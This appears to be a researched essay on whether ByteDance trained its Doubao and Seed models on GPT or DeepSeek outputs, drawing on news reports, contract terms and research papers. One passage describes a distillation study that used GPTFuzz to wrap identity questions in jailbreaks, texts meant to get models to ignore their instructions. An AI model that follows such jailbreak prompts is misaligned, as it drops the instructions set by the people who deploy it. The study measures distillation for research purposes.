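Embeddings cope better with rewording. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and it places texts with similar meanings close together. Engineers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

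similarity = (a · g) / (|a| |g|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Replacing "is" with "was" or swapping two clauses barely changes it. But two people who independently give the same correct answer will also score close to 1. One solution is to compare annotators with each other. If nine of them score about 0.80 against GPT's answer to a question and the tenth scores 0.97, the tenth is worth checking more closely.

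These models were also imperfect in 2023. Wang, Cao and colleagues noted in *Sim-GPT* (2023), published a few months after the inspection, that much of the data available for training them was only partly related to how similar two texts are. They had GPT-4 create labelled sentence pairs and trained a similarity model on those. To use this method, ByteDance would have had to decide whether a tool for finding GPT data could itself be trained on GPT data.

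A classifier can work without GPT's answer to the same question. Engineers collect answers they know were written by people or by GPT, and train a model to tell the two apart. The classifier gives each new text a score, and the engineers investigate texts that score above a threshold they choose. It can use any pattern that separates the two groups, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary or frequent use of lists. Gudibande and colleagues' results show how regular some of these patterns were in ChatGPT's answers. But a classifier trained on one version of GPT may do badly on the next, and it may mistake formal, orderly human writing for GPT's.

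The last method is to search for phrases that suggest an answer came from GPT. In 2023, ChatGPT often called itself an AI language model, named OpenAI as its maker, or said that its knowledge ended in September 2021. A careless annotator might paste this in. But annotators write the answers that a chatbot is supposed to give, so their instructions may have called for "As an AI, I can't do that". A reference to OpenAI is harder to explain, but anyone who rereads the answer before submitting it will delete it, so the search mainly finds annotators who don't check their work.

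A watermark would have been more reliable than any of these. *OpenAI's unreleased ChatGPT detector*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a method OpenAI developed that slightly alters how the model chooses tokens. This leaves a statistical pattern that readers won't notice but OpenAI's detector can find. OpenAI had not released the detector, so ByteDance could only look for resemblance.

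### What the flags would mean

Even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones when what it is looking for is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that ByteDance sampled 10,000 answers and that GPT had written 50 of them (0.5%). Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of GPT's answers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

The detector then flags 45 of the 50 GPT answers and 1% of the 9,950 human answers, or about 100, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. If GPT had written 10% of the answers instead, 900 of its 990 flags would be right. The detector is therefore much more useful for confirming that GPT data is widespread than for finding a small amount of it.

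In principle, ByteDance could estimate how much GPT text it had without knowing which answers came from GPT, but it would need to know very accurately how often the detector flags human writing. If the rate were 1%, 10,000 human-written answers would produce about 100 flags, give or take 10 or so by chance. With 145 flags, ByteDance could then be fairly confident that some of the answers came from GPT. But if the true rate for its own annotators were 1.5%, perhaps because they write more formally than the people on whom engineers tested the detector, 10,000 human-written answers would produce about 150 flags. In that case, 145 flags would be consistent with no GPT text at all.

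ByteDance said it sampled in batches, which may have helped a great deal if each batch came from one annotator or contractor. An honest annotator with 200 answers would get about 2 flags, while one who used GPT for half of them would get about 91, an obvious difference. An annotator who used GPT for only 2 of the 200 would get about 4 flags, which could easily be chance. A check like this should therefore catch heavy GPT use but miss occasional use. It can also be unfair to someone who naturally writes like GPT, because their own answers will be flagged repeatedly.

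Deleting the 45 answers would remove GPT's text from the sample but not from the rest of the training set, where it would still account for 0.5% of the text, or 5,000 answers in a set of a million. To remove the rest, ByteDance would have to trace the flagged answers to the people who wrote them and discard or recheck everything those people had submitted.

Whether 5,000 answers matter is debatable. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, 3,000 selected conversations were enough to turn LLaMA into a passable chatbot, but those conversations were not mixed with other data, while the 5,000 answers here would be mixed with 995,000 human ones. 高允毅 cites research from Meta in which one part synthetic data in a thousand was enough to cause "model collapse", a loss of ability in models trained on machine-written text. That finding concerns machine-written data in general. If it applied here,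 ByteDance would need a far more sensitive check than the one in this example.

### GPT text that nobody pasted in

Annotators' answers are easier to check for GPT data than text from the web, which makes up most of a language model's training text. ByteDance knows who wrote each answer and what question it was answering, but it doesn't have that information for web text.

By the summer of 2023, people had been publishing ChatGPT's writing in blog posts, product descriptions and forum answers for more than six months, so a company that collected new web pages would have collected some of it. Taken literally, ByteDance's requirement would forbid this text too, because GPT generated it, but no developer could comply perfectly. 胡说成理 observes that AI outputs have by now cross-contaminated training data around the world.

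The detector from the example would help little. Applied to a billion web pages, it would discard about 10 million that people had written, possibly including some of the best, and would still miss a tenth of GPT's pages. Using only pages saved before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is a cruder method, but it works better for 2023. Those pages contain very little GPT text, although GPT-3 had already been available to developers for a while. However, a model trained only on them would have no information about 2023, which is a serious defect in a chatbot that people expect to discuss the news.

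ByteDance's example of its September measures concerned annotators, and its statement didn't mention the web. A sensible reading of the rule is that it forbade deliberately adding GPT's answers but allowed any that came in from the web. On that reading, small traces of GPT in a ByteDance model would not show that anyone had broken the rule.

Outsiders are in an even weaker position because they have neither the training data nor the API logs. The Next Web points out that AI companies detect distillation mainly from usage patterns, not from anything visible in the finished model. Analysts cited by 鞭牛士 (2026), in *张一鸣：字节不会依赖人工智能蒸馏技术*, said people outside ByteDance would find it hard to verify even the stricter promise of 2026, although The Paper reported in August 2026 that the company uses API checks to enforce it.

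Recording the source of each document when it arrives would work better than any detector, because engineers could later remove a whole category without guessing. ByteDance could do this for at least one kind of data by August 2025, when it released the Seed-OSS models. According to 胡说成理, it published two versions of the base model, one trained with synthetic instruction data and one without, because such data might affect other people's research. To make the second version, the team had to know which of its instruction data a model had written. The two versions don't show which model wrote that data, or whether that model was ByteDance's own.

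## December 2023: the report that ByteDance built its model with OpenAI's API

Alex Heath's Verge article of 15 December 2023, *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI’s tech to build a competitor*, is the best outside evidence of what Project Seed did with GPT that year. Heath had internal documents, messages between employees, and at least one source with first-hand knowledge.

### What Heath reported

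According to Heath, the documents confirmed that the Seed team had relied on the API during "nearly every phase of development", including training and evaluation. He called the use "more brazen" early in the project. Employees regularly reached their maximum API allowance, which he took as a sign of how "rampant" the misuse was.

He had also seen conversations on Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging platform, about how to "whitewash" the evidence through "data desensitization". AI Business' *TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI’s API to Build Rival Models* defines desensitization as masking data, usually to protect personal or commercially sensitive information. For GPT's answers, this would presumably mean deleting references to OpenAI and rewording whatever sounded like ChatGPT. An engineer who did this well could defeat the kind of similarity check that ByteDance later said it ran in September.

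The word also has an innocent use, since a careful company removes customers' details before sending text to someone else's API. Heath read the conversations and understood them as concealment, but he quoted only a few words and gave no date. The date matters because messages from February would show that engineers knew they were breaking OpenAI's terms, while messages from June would suggest that they were also evading ByteDance's own rule, if it existed by then.

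The same documents contained the order to stop using GPT-generated text. Heath placed the order around the time Chinese regulators approved Doubao for public release. His sources said employees still used the API in ways that broke OpenAI's and Microsoft's terms, such as to evaluate the model behind Doubao. One insider said of the company's concern for legality that "they really just don't want to get caught".

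Heath thought ByteDance took the risk because its team was under tremendous pressure to deliver quickly. Management had told the team to match GPT-3.5 by the end of 2023 and GPT-4 by the middle of 2024. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the software company Databricks, told Heath that many start-ups were "just taking that risk" with proprietary models, but everyone Heath spoke to found such behaviour highly unusual for a company of ByteDance's size.

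The article is strong evidence that ByteDance used GPT widely, but weaker evidence of what the team used it for and when. "Training" could mean that the model learned to reproduce GPT's answers, or that engineers used GPT's labels to sort other people's writing. The order to stop using GPT-generated *text* suggests that the team had been using whole passages as well as scores. But Heath gave no dated example of GPT text entering the training set after April, so his findings contradict ByteDance's later account less directly than the headline suggests.

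### "Minimal" use and "rampant" misuse

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told Heath the same day that ByteDance's use of the API had been "minimal", but that OpenAI had suspended the company's account while it investigated. If it found a breach, OpenAI would either close the account or ask ByteDance to make changes. The Verge's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance’s account* (2023) printed this statement and noted that most of ByteDance's GPT use had gone through Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

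That may reconcile the two descriptions. Felix was talking about "our API", meaning the service OpenAI sells directly. A company that buys OpenAI's models through Azure is Microsoft's customer, and its requests might not appear in OpenAI's figures for its own accounts. ByteDance could therefore have used OpenAI's models heavily while buying very little from OpenAI directly. In that case, OpenAI's suspension closed the smaller of the two channels.

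Even "minimal" use of the API could produce enough data to train a model. Alpaca's 52,000 training examples cost less than $500 to generate, and OpenAI would hardly notice an account that spent that much.

The API limits are also hard to interpret, because Heath did not report how large they were. Suppose, for illustration, that the team could use 100,000 tokens a minute. If a question and its answer take 500 tokens together, the team could collect 200 pairs a minute and match the size of Alpaca's dataset in under four and a half hours.

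Evaluation would use up the same allowance. Suppose the team tested 20 versions of its model on 1,000 questions and had GPT compare each answer with a reference answer twice, swapping the order because models used as graders tend to favour one position. At 1,500 tokens each, those 40,000 requests would take ten hours. Employees could therefore have hit the limit regularly without training on any of GPT's answers, though they could equally have been building a very large training set.

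Microsoft was better placed than OpenAI to find out, since it sold ByteDance most of its access. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw told Heath that customers had to apply for the Azure service, and that Microsoft had processes to detect misuse and cut off companies that violated its code of conduct. His statement did not mention ByteDance. Heath asked Microsoft whether it would follow OpenAI and suspend ByteDance. On 18 December, Xu wrote that Microsoft had yet to comment. TikTok was still buying OpenAI's models through Microsoft in March 2024, according to The Information, so any suspension by Microsoft can't have lasted long.

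OpenAI does not appear to have announced what its investigation found, or whether ByteDance got its account back. The suspension does not show that OpenAI had found a breach, because its *Business terms* (2023), in the version of 14 November, allowed it to suspend a customer to prevent a credible risk of harm to OpenAI. The terms also gave a customer thirty days to fix a material breach before OpenAI could end the contract on that ground. ByteDance later said it had stopped in April, which amounts to a claim that it had fixed the problem long before anyone complained.

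Under the same terms, OpenAI could use a customer's requests and answers to enforce its policies, so it could have looked at what ByteDance sent. Thousands of varied instructions, each sent once, would suggest that someone was building a training set. But when a customer asks GPT which of two answers is better, the request looks the same whether the customer uses the result in a test report or as training data. Even complete logs might not have shown how ByteDance used such results, and OpenAI's logs would have covered only the direct account.

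### What the contracts prohibited

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) of 14 March were in force in April 2023, when ByteDance says it adopted its rule. They prohibited customers from using "output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". By December, the business terms prohibited customers from using output "to develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services", wording that was already in the edition of OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) dated 28 August. A similar ban remains in OpenAI's later *Services Agreement*.

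Both versions depend on the verb "develop", which covers more than training. ByteDance's April rule covered only what went into the training set. Scoring one's own model with GPT falls under "develop" but outside the April rule, and ByteDance openly continued to do it.

Heath treated evaluation as a violation of OpenAI's terms. ByteDance evidently disagreed, since it told Jiang in the same statement that it used the API for "score benchmarking" and took OpenAI's terms seriously. Felix's statement did not address whether evaluation was a violation.

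Whether evaluation breaks the contract probably depends on the kind of evaluation. In plain benchmarking, where a team compares two models' scores on the same test, the engineers get only a number, often one that OpenAI has already published. Developers routinely publish GPT's scores beside their own. A team under orders to match GPT-3.5 by the end of the year also has to find out how good GPT-3.5 is. The team arguably uses GPT's output to decide what to work on next, but counting that as a breach seems too strict, because it would rule out almost any comparison by a competitor.

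Using GPT to grade versions of a model and keeping the highest-scoring one is much harder to defend. That looks like development in the ordinary sense of the word, even though none of GPT's text enters the training data. ByteDance's phrase "such as score benchmarking" leaves open whether it did this too.

The business terms list two exceptions. Customers may fine-tune OpenAI's own models on the output, and they may use it to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data" as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. The absence of an exception for evaluation could mean that OpenAI didn't intend to allow it, or that the clause never covered evaluation in the first place.

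Under the August wording, the exception for classifiers would have allowed ByteDance to have GPT rate a sample of web pages, train a small classifier on the ratings, and keep it in-house. If ByteDance then used the classifier to choose pages for Doubao's training data, GPT's ratings would have indirectly shaped a competing model, and it is unclear whether OpenAI meant to permit that. But ByteDance could hardly have relied on the exception for the "annotating" that its spokesperson Jodi Seth described to Heath, because she said the data had been in the company's training data.

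The March terms also barred customers from passing off OpenAI's output as human writing, so whitewashing GPT's answers would have been a separate breach if it meant disguising them as a person's work. Customers could use the service only in places that OpenAI supported. Jiang noted that OpenAI had not made its service officially available in mainland China. Most of the Seed team worked there, although some members were in the United States. An engineer who checked the terms in April would therefore have found at least two reasons to stop using OpenAI's own API from Beijing, one concerning distillation and the other location.

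ByteDance told several reporters that Doubao was available only in China, where OpenAI did not sell anything. It might have used this to argue that Doubao did not "compete" with OpenAI, but it doesn't seem to have done so, and the argument would have been weak. The clause refers to competition with OpenAI's products and does not mention countries. Heath also found that people outside China could apparently reach Doubao, and the Seed team was developing a business chatbot platform to be sold through ByteDance's cloud division.

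For the Azure traffic, Microsoft's contract matters more than OpenAI's. Heath wrote that Microsoft had the same policy, and The Decoder's *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft* repeats this. DailyAI, a news site, quotes a broader Microsoft clause, under which customers may not use its AI services "to create, train, or improve (directly or indirectly) any other AI service". If that clause governed ByteDance's purchases, grading its own model with GPT would be very hard to justify, since the purpose of grading is to improve the model. But Microsoft has different contracts for different products, and it is unclear whether this clause applied to Azure's OpenAI service. A few months later, a customer asked about this on Microsoft's support forum. Takizawa (2024), in *Are there any restrictions on the handling of output*, could not find a ban like OpenAI's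 in the Azure terms, and nobody answered. This is weak evidence that there was no such ban, but it suggests that an engineer could have missed it.

### ByteDance's two replies

ByteDance's first reply was Seth's statement to Heath about annotation and the removal of the data around mid-2023. She was responding to a detailed list of the facts he planned to report. Seth added that ByteDance had a licence from Microsoft to use GPT.

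Two days later, after OpenAI had suspended the account, ByteDance began telling other outlets about the small experimental model instead. It told AI Business that this practice "stopped immediately" in April. Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023) presented the company's response as a rebuttal, although ByteDance had twice confirmed making some use of GPT in its early work.

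ByteDance didn't withdraw its first reply, and its spokespeople repeated the sentence about the Microsoft licence to CNN word for word, as He reported. But the company's account no longer mentioned the middle of the year or used the word "annotating". Instead of Project Seed, the effort behind Doubao, it now described a small model that nobody outside the company ever saw. Each of these changes made the episode look earlier or smaller.

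The two replies may describe different things. Some engineers could have trained a small test model on GPT's answers and stopped in April, while others used GPT to label data for the main model and removed those labels in the summer. Nobody at ByteDance has said this, but it would make both replies entirely true. It would also mean that after the suspension, the company told reporters about the less serious use and left out the other.

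In the replies that reporters quoted, ByteDance did not address the Lark messages or the API limits, or explain what it meant by removing the data. Deleting examples from a training set has no effect on a model already trained on them, because what it learned is in its parameters. To remove GPT's influence, engineers have to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on GPT data and retrain from there.

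If GPT data had entered only in post-training, the team could keep the base model and repeat only the last stage without it. If it had entered earlier, they would have to repeat much more. The team would also have to look for indirect traces. Suppose an early Seed model was trained on GPT's answers and then generated training examples for its successor. The successor could have picked up GPT's habits even though its training set contained no GPT-generated text. Seth told Heath only that the data had been removed from the training set, so her statement doesn't settle whether GPT had influenced the first public version of Doubao.

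### Comparing the dates

Between them, Heath and ByteDance gave four dates for the end of GPT use or for steps to control it:

| Date in 2023 | What ByteDance did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | stopped the experiments and barred GPT data from training sets | ByteDance, to Jiang, He and others, from 17 December |
| Around the middle of the year | removed GPT data from its training data | Seth, to Heath, by 15 December |
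| Around Doubao's regulatory approval | ordered the Seed team to stop using GPT text at any stage of development | internal documents seen by Heath |
| September | inspected its use of GPT and took measures to make it compliant | ByteDance, to Xu's source The Paper and to Pandaily, 17–18 December |

Only the order around Doubao's approval comes from documents that an outsider saw. The other three dates are ByteDance's own.

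The last two rows may describe one event, since an inspection that finds problems often ends with a stricter order to staff. Chinese regulators cleared a first group of chatbots, including Doubao, for public release at the end of August 2023, and ByteDance's inspection followed in September. OpenAI's business terms are dated 28 August, so the new contract wording may have prompted the inspection, though ByteDance has not said so. The public launch would have been reason enough, because outsiders could now question Doubao and notice if it claimed to come from OpenAI.

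If that is right, ByteDance acted in April, in early summer and around the start of September. Whether these actions reflect a real rule depends on what happened in April.

Perhaps ByteDance issued the rule then and employees did not follow it. That would explain why GPT data was still in the training set in the summer, and why ByteDance had to give another order later. It would also fit the September inspection, since ByteDance would have had more reason to search its employees' work for GPT's phrasing if it did not trust them to comply. The deadlines for matching GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave engineers a strong reason to break the rule. But this explanation does not fit the claim that the practice "stopped immediately". It would also make the rule much less impressive, because employees would have mostly ignored it for the first few months.

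ByteDance may instead have started with a narrow rule and widened it in steps. In April it kept GPT's answers out of the training set for large models. Labels made with GPT may not have counted at first, and the company removed them in the summer. Around September it extended the ban to every stage of development. This would explain why ByteDance and Heath describe such different prohibitions, without anyone having lied. It would also explain how Heath's sources could see heavy API use after April while ByteDance maintained that it had stopped training on GPT's answers. It doesn't explain the Lark messages, unless they date from before April or concerned the labels. It also fits poorly with the continued use of GPT for evaluation, which the wider ban should have ended.

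It is also possible that ByteDance chose the April date afterwards. This would explain why Seth apparently didn't mention April to Heath, even though a rule adopted eight months earlier would have been her best defence. It would also explain why the company moved to the earlier date only after OpenAI had suspended its account. The earlier date was useful because it put the misconduct before Doubao's launch and close to the start of the project, when inexperience was a plausible excuse.

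There are reasons to doubt that ByteDance made it up, however. A company inventing a date would have done better to pick one that matched what its spokesperson had told The Verge two days before. ByteDance also told CNN that it had announced the rule internally and trained its engineers, according to He, so many employees would have known if this was false. Their silence supports ByteDance's account only modestly, because Heath reported that people on Project Seed had to sign separate nondisclosure agreements. Seth may also have told Heath about April and Heath left it out, or Seth may not yet have heard the details from the model team.

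A milder version is more plausible, in which something did happen in April, such as a review of the API contract or a message telling engineers to be careful, and the company described it in December as a clear rule. People at companies under pressure often remember past decisions as firmer than they were. This version is also compatible with either of the other explanations, because engineers can easily ignore a vague instruction and the company can easily tighten it later.

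The dates best fit a limited rule that ByteDance introduced in April, enforced unevenly, and tightened before or soon after Doubao's launch. If that is what happened, Heath was right that the Seed team had relied on GPT and was still using it, and ByteDance was right that it had restricted the most obvious form of distillation before he wrote. But the April date, which matters most, rests on the company's word. If ByteDance announced the rule to its staff that month, a dated message ought to exist, perhaps on Lark, where Heath found the others. ByteDance has not published one, and no reporter describes having seen it.

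## 2024 and 2025: public evidence on whether the rule was kept

In 2024 and 2025, ByteDance released new models, and its researchers published papers describing their training data. This evidence doesn't depend on unnamed insiders. It is fairly consistent with the narrow claim that ByteDance kept GPT's answers out of its main models, but it contradicts the wider claim that the company had banned distilling rival models since 2023.

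### The promise about Doubao-1.5-pro

On 22 January 2025, ByteDance released Doubao-1.5-pro, which outperforms much larger models, according to Doubao's research page. The company began rolling it out in the Doubao app and sold access to developers. The announcement, which the newsletter datayuan reposted in English as *Doubao large model 1.5Pro is officially released*, included the sentence "Data generated by any other model was not used during model training."

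This goes well beyond the 2023 rule, which concerned only GPT, because it also covers Claude, DeepSeek's models and every open-weight model. Taken literally, it even excludes text generated by ByteDance's other models, which would rule out self-distillation, though the company may have meant only other companies' models.

ByteDance had a commercial reason to say this in January 2025. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released two days earlier, had just overshadowed ByteDance's own model. 胡说成理 recalls that people in the industry were speculating, without proof, that DeepSeek had trained on American models' outputs. ByteDance could at least present its own model as home-grown.

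The sentence is good evidence that, a year and a half before the 2026 headlines, ByteDance was publicly claiming not to distil. It is much weaker evidence that the claim was true, because ByteDance published no training data with it. The claim also can't be literally true if the model learned from recent web pages, since AI models generated some of those pages.

It is also unclear whether "data" includes judgements. ByteDance's next important paper, *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), describes a reasoning model that ByteDance opened to customers for testing on 17 April. The Seed team trained it on several hundred thousand competition problems, more than 80% of them in mathematics. They had Doubao-Pro 1.5 try each problem several times and threw out those it always solved. Some of the remaining problems had wrong reference answers, so the team also had what the paper calls "SOTA reasoning models"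 (state-of-the-art) answer them.

The team didn't name these models there. It had written "our model" one step earlier, so the change of wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that at least some of them belonged to other companies. Using a competitor's model to check an answer key is closer to labelling than to copying, because Seed's model never has to predict the competitor's sentences. But it would be hard to reconcile with a promise to use no data from other models.

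### Did Doubao resemble GPT?

The best outside test also dates from January 2025. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much well-known models had learned from other models in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. The researchers came from several universities and research institutes and two companies, including ByteDance's Chinese competitor 01.AI. None listed ByteDance as an affiliation.

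The first test tries to make a model misidentify itself. It starts with 50 prompts in several languages, with questions such as "Which team or company developed you?" A program called GPTFuzz wraps these in jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to ignore its instructions, and keeps rewriting the jailbreaks that work. GPT-4o-mini then compares each answer with a list of facts, such as that ByteDance developed Doubao. Under the strict score, an answer counts against a model only if it identifies the model as another known model or attributes it to another company.

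DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max each did this in 25% of cases. About a third of Qwen-Max's failures involved Claude. Doubao-Pro-32k and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost no suspicious answers.

In the second test, a model graded how closely each model's answers resembled those of GPT-4o, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar). The questions came from three collections: difficult general requests, mathematics problems and ShareGPT conversations. Lee and colleagues also calculated a simpler measure based on shared pairs of neighbouring words. Some of their results were:

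| Model | Graded similarity to GPT-4o | Shared word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 | 0.213 |
| Doubao-Pro-32k | 3.720 | 0.216 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.880 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.174 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, earlier version | 4.240 | 0.269 |

Doubao did well again, with only Llama less similar to GPT-4o and all the other Chinese models more similar. When similarity was measured by shared word pairs, however, Doubao's score was almost level with DeepSeek-V3's and further from Claude's and Gemini's, so its good result depends partly on the measure used.

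Lee and colleagues concluded that Doubao, Claude and Gemini showed unusually little distillation. That is encouraging for ByteDance, but neither test can rule out distillation.

A distilled model can easily pass the identity test, by accident or on purpose, because post-training normally includes teaching a model its own name. The base version of Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 claimed a false identity in 21% of cases, while the post-trained version never did. ByteDance offered Doubao-Pro only as a finished product, so outsiders couldn't test the base model, where traces of a teacher model would be easier to find.

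Microsoft's Phi-4 is an even clearer case. Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed to distil GPT, yet it mostly said that Microsoft had made it, alone or with OpenAI. They suspected that its developers had carefully edited the training data about its identity. The "data desensitization" that Seed employees discussed on Lark in 2023 could have had the same effect, so if a model doesn't name OpenAI as its maker, its developers may have either avoided GPT's answers or removed OpenAI's name from them.

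The similarity test can give low scores even to models known to have been trained on another model's answers. Lee and colleagues also examined six models that DeepSeek had openly made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. On mathematics problems, these scored between 3.24 and 3.78 when compared with R1. Doubao's 3.72 against GPT-4o came from a wider range of questions, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a score that low can't rule out that Doubao learned from GPT.

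The test is also bad at identifying the teacher. The largest Llama student scored 3.78 against R1, its teacher, and 3.76 against OpenAI's o1-preview. This is partly because R1 itself was very similar to o1-preview, at 4.68, but an investigator would also have to tell similar models apart. Lee and colleagues did show that the score rises as a model trains on GPT-4o's answers, but they trained a small Qwen model on the test's own data, which is much easier to detect than a few thousand answers from another model among millions.

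As with any similarity check, a high score can also have an innocent cause, and a model giving the wrong name for itself is weak evidence of distillation too. In May 2026, developers asked Claude Opus 4.8 in Chinese what it was, and it answered that it was Qwen. Others got it to call itself DeepSeek. 胡说成理 reports that most technical observers blamed Chinese web pages full of AI-written text, not deliberate copying by Anthropic.

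Lee and colleagues tested Doubao-Pro-32k, so they did not test what ByteDance promised about Doubao-1.5-pro. Their results do make it less likely that ByteDance was still training Doubao on large amounts of unedited GPT text, because a model trained that way would probably have scored closer to DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen-Max on these tests.

### ByteDance researchers who trained on GPT's answers

Some ByteDance researchers openly distilled GPT after April 2023. In *ReFT* (2024), Luong, Zhang and four colleagues, who all listed ByteDance Research as their affiliation, tried to improve how small models solve school mathematics problems. They showed GPT-3.5-turbo a few worked solutions and had it write more for training, some in words and some as short Python programs. This produced about 51,000 solutions, almost the size of Alpaca's dataset, across their three main collections of problems.

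They first trained two existing models on these solutions, one of them Meta's 7-billion-parameter CodeLLAMA. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. On GSM8K, a standard set of school math problems, CodeLLAMA writing its solutions in words solved 43.6% after training only on GPT's solutions and 53.3% after reinforcement learning.

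The paper is poor evidence that Seed broke its 2023 rule. ByteDance described the rule as coming from "the model team" and concerning the training data of its models. Luong and colleagues weren't writing as members of Seed, used other companies' base models, and didn't connect their result to a product. But the paper does show that ByteDance as a whole was not keeping GPT-generated text out of its researchers' training sets, and that the researchers felt no need to hide this, even weeks after The Verge's article.

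The second case is larger but less clearly ByteDance's own work. In *LLaVA-Video*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about videos. Three of the seven researchers worked at ByteDance and the others at universities in Singapore and Beijing. The team gave GPT-4o one frame per second from 178,510 videos. GPT-4o described each ten-second stretch, summarized the plot every thirty seconds, and described the whole video. It then used these descriptions to write 16 types of questions and answers, such as why somebody did something or how many times they did it.

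The result was about 1.3 million training examples, 25 times as many as Alpaca had. The team used them to train a model built on Alibaba's Qwen2, and planned to release both the data and the model publicly. Training a model on GPT's outputs is distillation in the ordinary sense. The ByteDance researchers could hardly have put their names on this work if the company had banned all its staff from training on those outputs.

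Zhang and colleagues don't say who paid for the GPT-4o requests. The first author was at Nanyang Technological University, so the requests may have gone through a university account, in which case ByteDance's API checks would not have detected them. The paper also doesn't mention Seed. A lenient reading is that ByteDance let its employees follow academic practice when they joined academic projects, while holding Doubao to a stricter standard. Many companies separate research from products in this way, but on that reading the ban applied only to products.

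### What Seed did with DeepSeek

That excuse doesn't apply to *Seed-Coder* (2025), which ByteDance Seed published under its own name in June. The paper describes a family of programming models with 8 billion parameters, which Seed released openly. Seed used models from DeepSeek, a direct competitor, at two points in the training.

The first was data selection. Seed had collected code from GitHub and wanted to discard the worst of it. Researchers used DeepSeek-V2-Chat to score 222,066 files from 0 to 10 on how readable, well organized, clear and reusable they were. They kept only the scores, trained a much smaller model to predict them, and ran that model over the whole collection. Then they dropped roughly the lowest-scoring tenth, which left about a trillion tokens.

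None of DeepSeek's text entered the programming model's training set at this stage, so on a narrow definition that model wasn't distilled from DeepSeek. The filter was, though, and it helped determine the programming model's training data.

Before choosing DeepSeek, the researchers compared its scores with those of GPT-4 Turbo and found them consistent. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. According to the documents Heath saw, ByteDance had already ordered the Seed team to stop using GPT text at any stage of development, so Seed was still using GPT to label code after that order. The team trained the final filter on DeepSeek's scores, so its use of GPT-4 Turbo may count as evaluation. The team said it chose DeepSeek to balance efficiency and accuracy, and did not mention any policy.

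The second use, in building the reasoning version, was much more direct. The team gathered DeepSeek-R1's solutions to programming competition problems, ran the programs, and kept only the solutions that worked. It added public collections of reasoning traces and fine-tuned Seed's base model on thousands of these examples before starting reinforcement learning. This is much the same sequence as in *ReFT*, with R1 in place of GPT-3.5.

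Seed was open about this. The paper uses the term "distillation data" and reports that the model performed better the more of this data it received in this first stage. The researchers still used only a small amount, because they thought a large amount might push the model beyond its real abilities and leave it less room to explore on its own. Their reason for limiting it was technical, and they evidently didn't think anyone had forbidden the method.

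Senior people should have known, because *Seed-Coder* lists Wu Yonghui, the head of basic research, under team management and thanks Zhu Wenjia for technical discussions. The work was done openly and senior staff were involved, though neither credit proves that Wu or Zhu read the passage about R1.

Seed's use of R1 complied with the 2023 rule as ByteDance had worded it, because R1 is not a GPT model. DeepSeek's licence also allowed this use, but the July 2026 policy would have prohibited it. *Seed-Coder* is therefore the best public evidence that the two policies differed, and it shows that the headline that ByteDance "banned distilling rival AI models in 2023" does not accurately describe what Seed did.

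A smaller detail in the paper may be worse for ByteDance. The team added programming conversations from WildChat to help the ordinary chat version of Seed-Coder handle realistic questions. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their messages and ChatGPT's replies.

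If Seed kept ChatGPT's replies, it put GPT-generated data into a training set, which the 2023 rule prohibited. It did not do so if it kept only the users' questions and had another model answer them, and the paper doesn't make clear which happened. The stated purpose was to prepare the model for real users' queries, which requires only the questions, and the team says elsewhere that it used language models to write both instructions and answers. The team doesn't name those models, although they produced much of a set of about three million examples.

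Seed-Coder was a small open model for researchers, not the model behind Doubao. The January promise concerned only Doubao-1.5-pro, and Seed may have applied stricter standards to that model, so the paper doesn't show that ByteDance lied about Doubao. It does make it harder to believe that the promise applied to everything Seed built, particularly as the company had made it only five months earlier.

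### Seed-OSS and its unnamed author

In August 2025, Seed released a larger open model, Seed-OSS-36B, trained on 12 trillion tokens. ByteDance published two versions of its base model, one trained with synthetic instruction data and one without, to help other researchers.

胡说成理 treats this as a sign that ByteDance was wary even of distilling its own models, which seems too generous. ByteDance's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025) reports that synthetic data improved the model's results on most benchmarks. ByteDance made the version with synthetic data the standard one and added "woSyn" to the name of the version without it. A company that distrusted synthetic data on principle would more naturally have made the version without it the standard one.

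ByteDance didn't disclose which model wrote the data, so we can't tell from the release whether the 2023 rule was working. If a Seed model wrote it, this was self-distillation, which both the rule and the later policy allow. If R1 wrote it, this would be the same practice as in *Seed-Coder*, but on a larger scale.

Outsiders could investigate this better than they could investigate Doubao. Anyone can download both base models, and Lee and colleagues found that base models give false identities much more often than finished ones. If the version trained with synthetic data called itself DeepSeek or ChatGPT far more often than the other, that data would be the likely cause. Equal rates would be less informative, because Seed could have removed other models' names from the data before training.

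### Buying GPT's answers for products

ByteDance also remained a customer for OpenAI's technology, since TikTok, as The Information reported, was still buying OpenAI's models through Microsoft in March 2024.

Buying OpenAI's answers for use in a product doesn't conflict with the rule, because the answers go to users and ByteDance doesn't train a model on them. ByteDance pays for each answer and still depends on OpenAI for more. If it trains its own model on the answers, it may eventually stop needing to buy them, which OpenAI's clause on competing models is meant to prevent.

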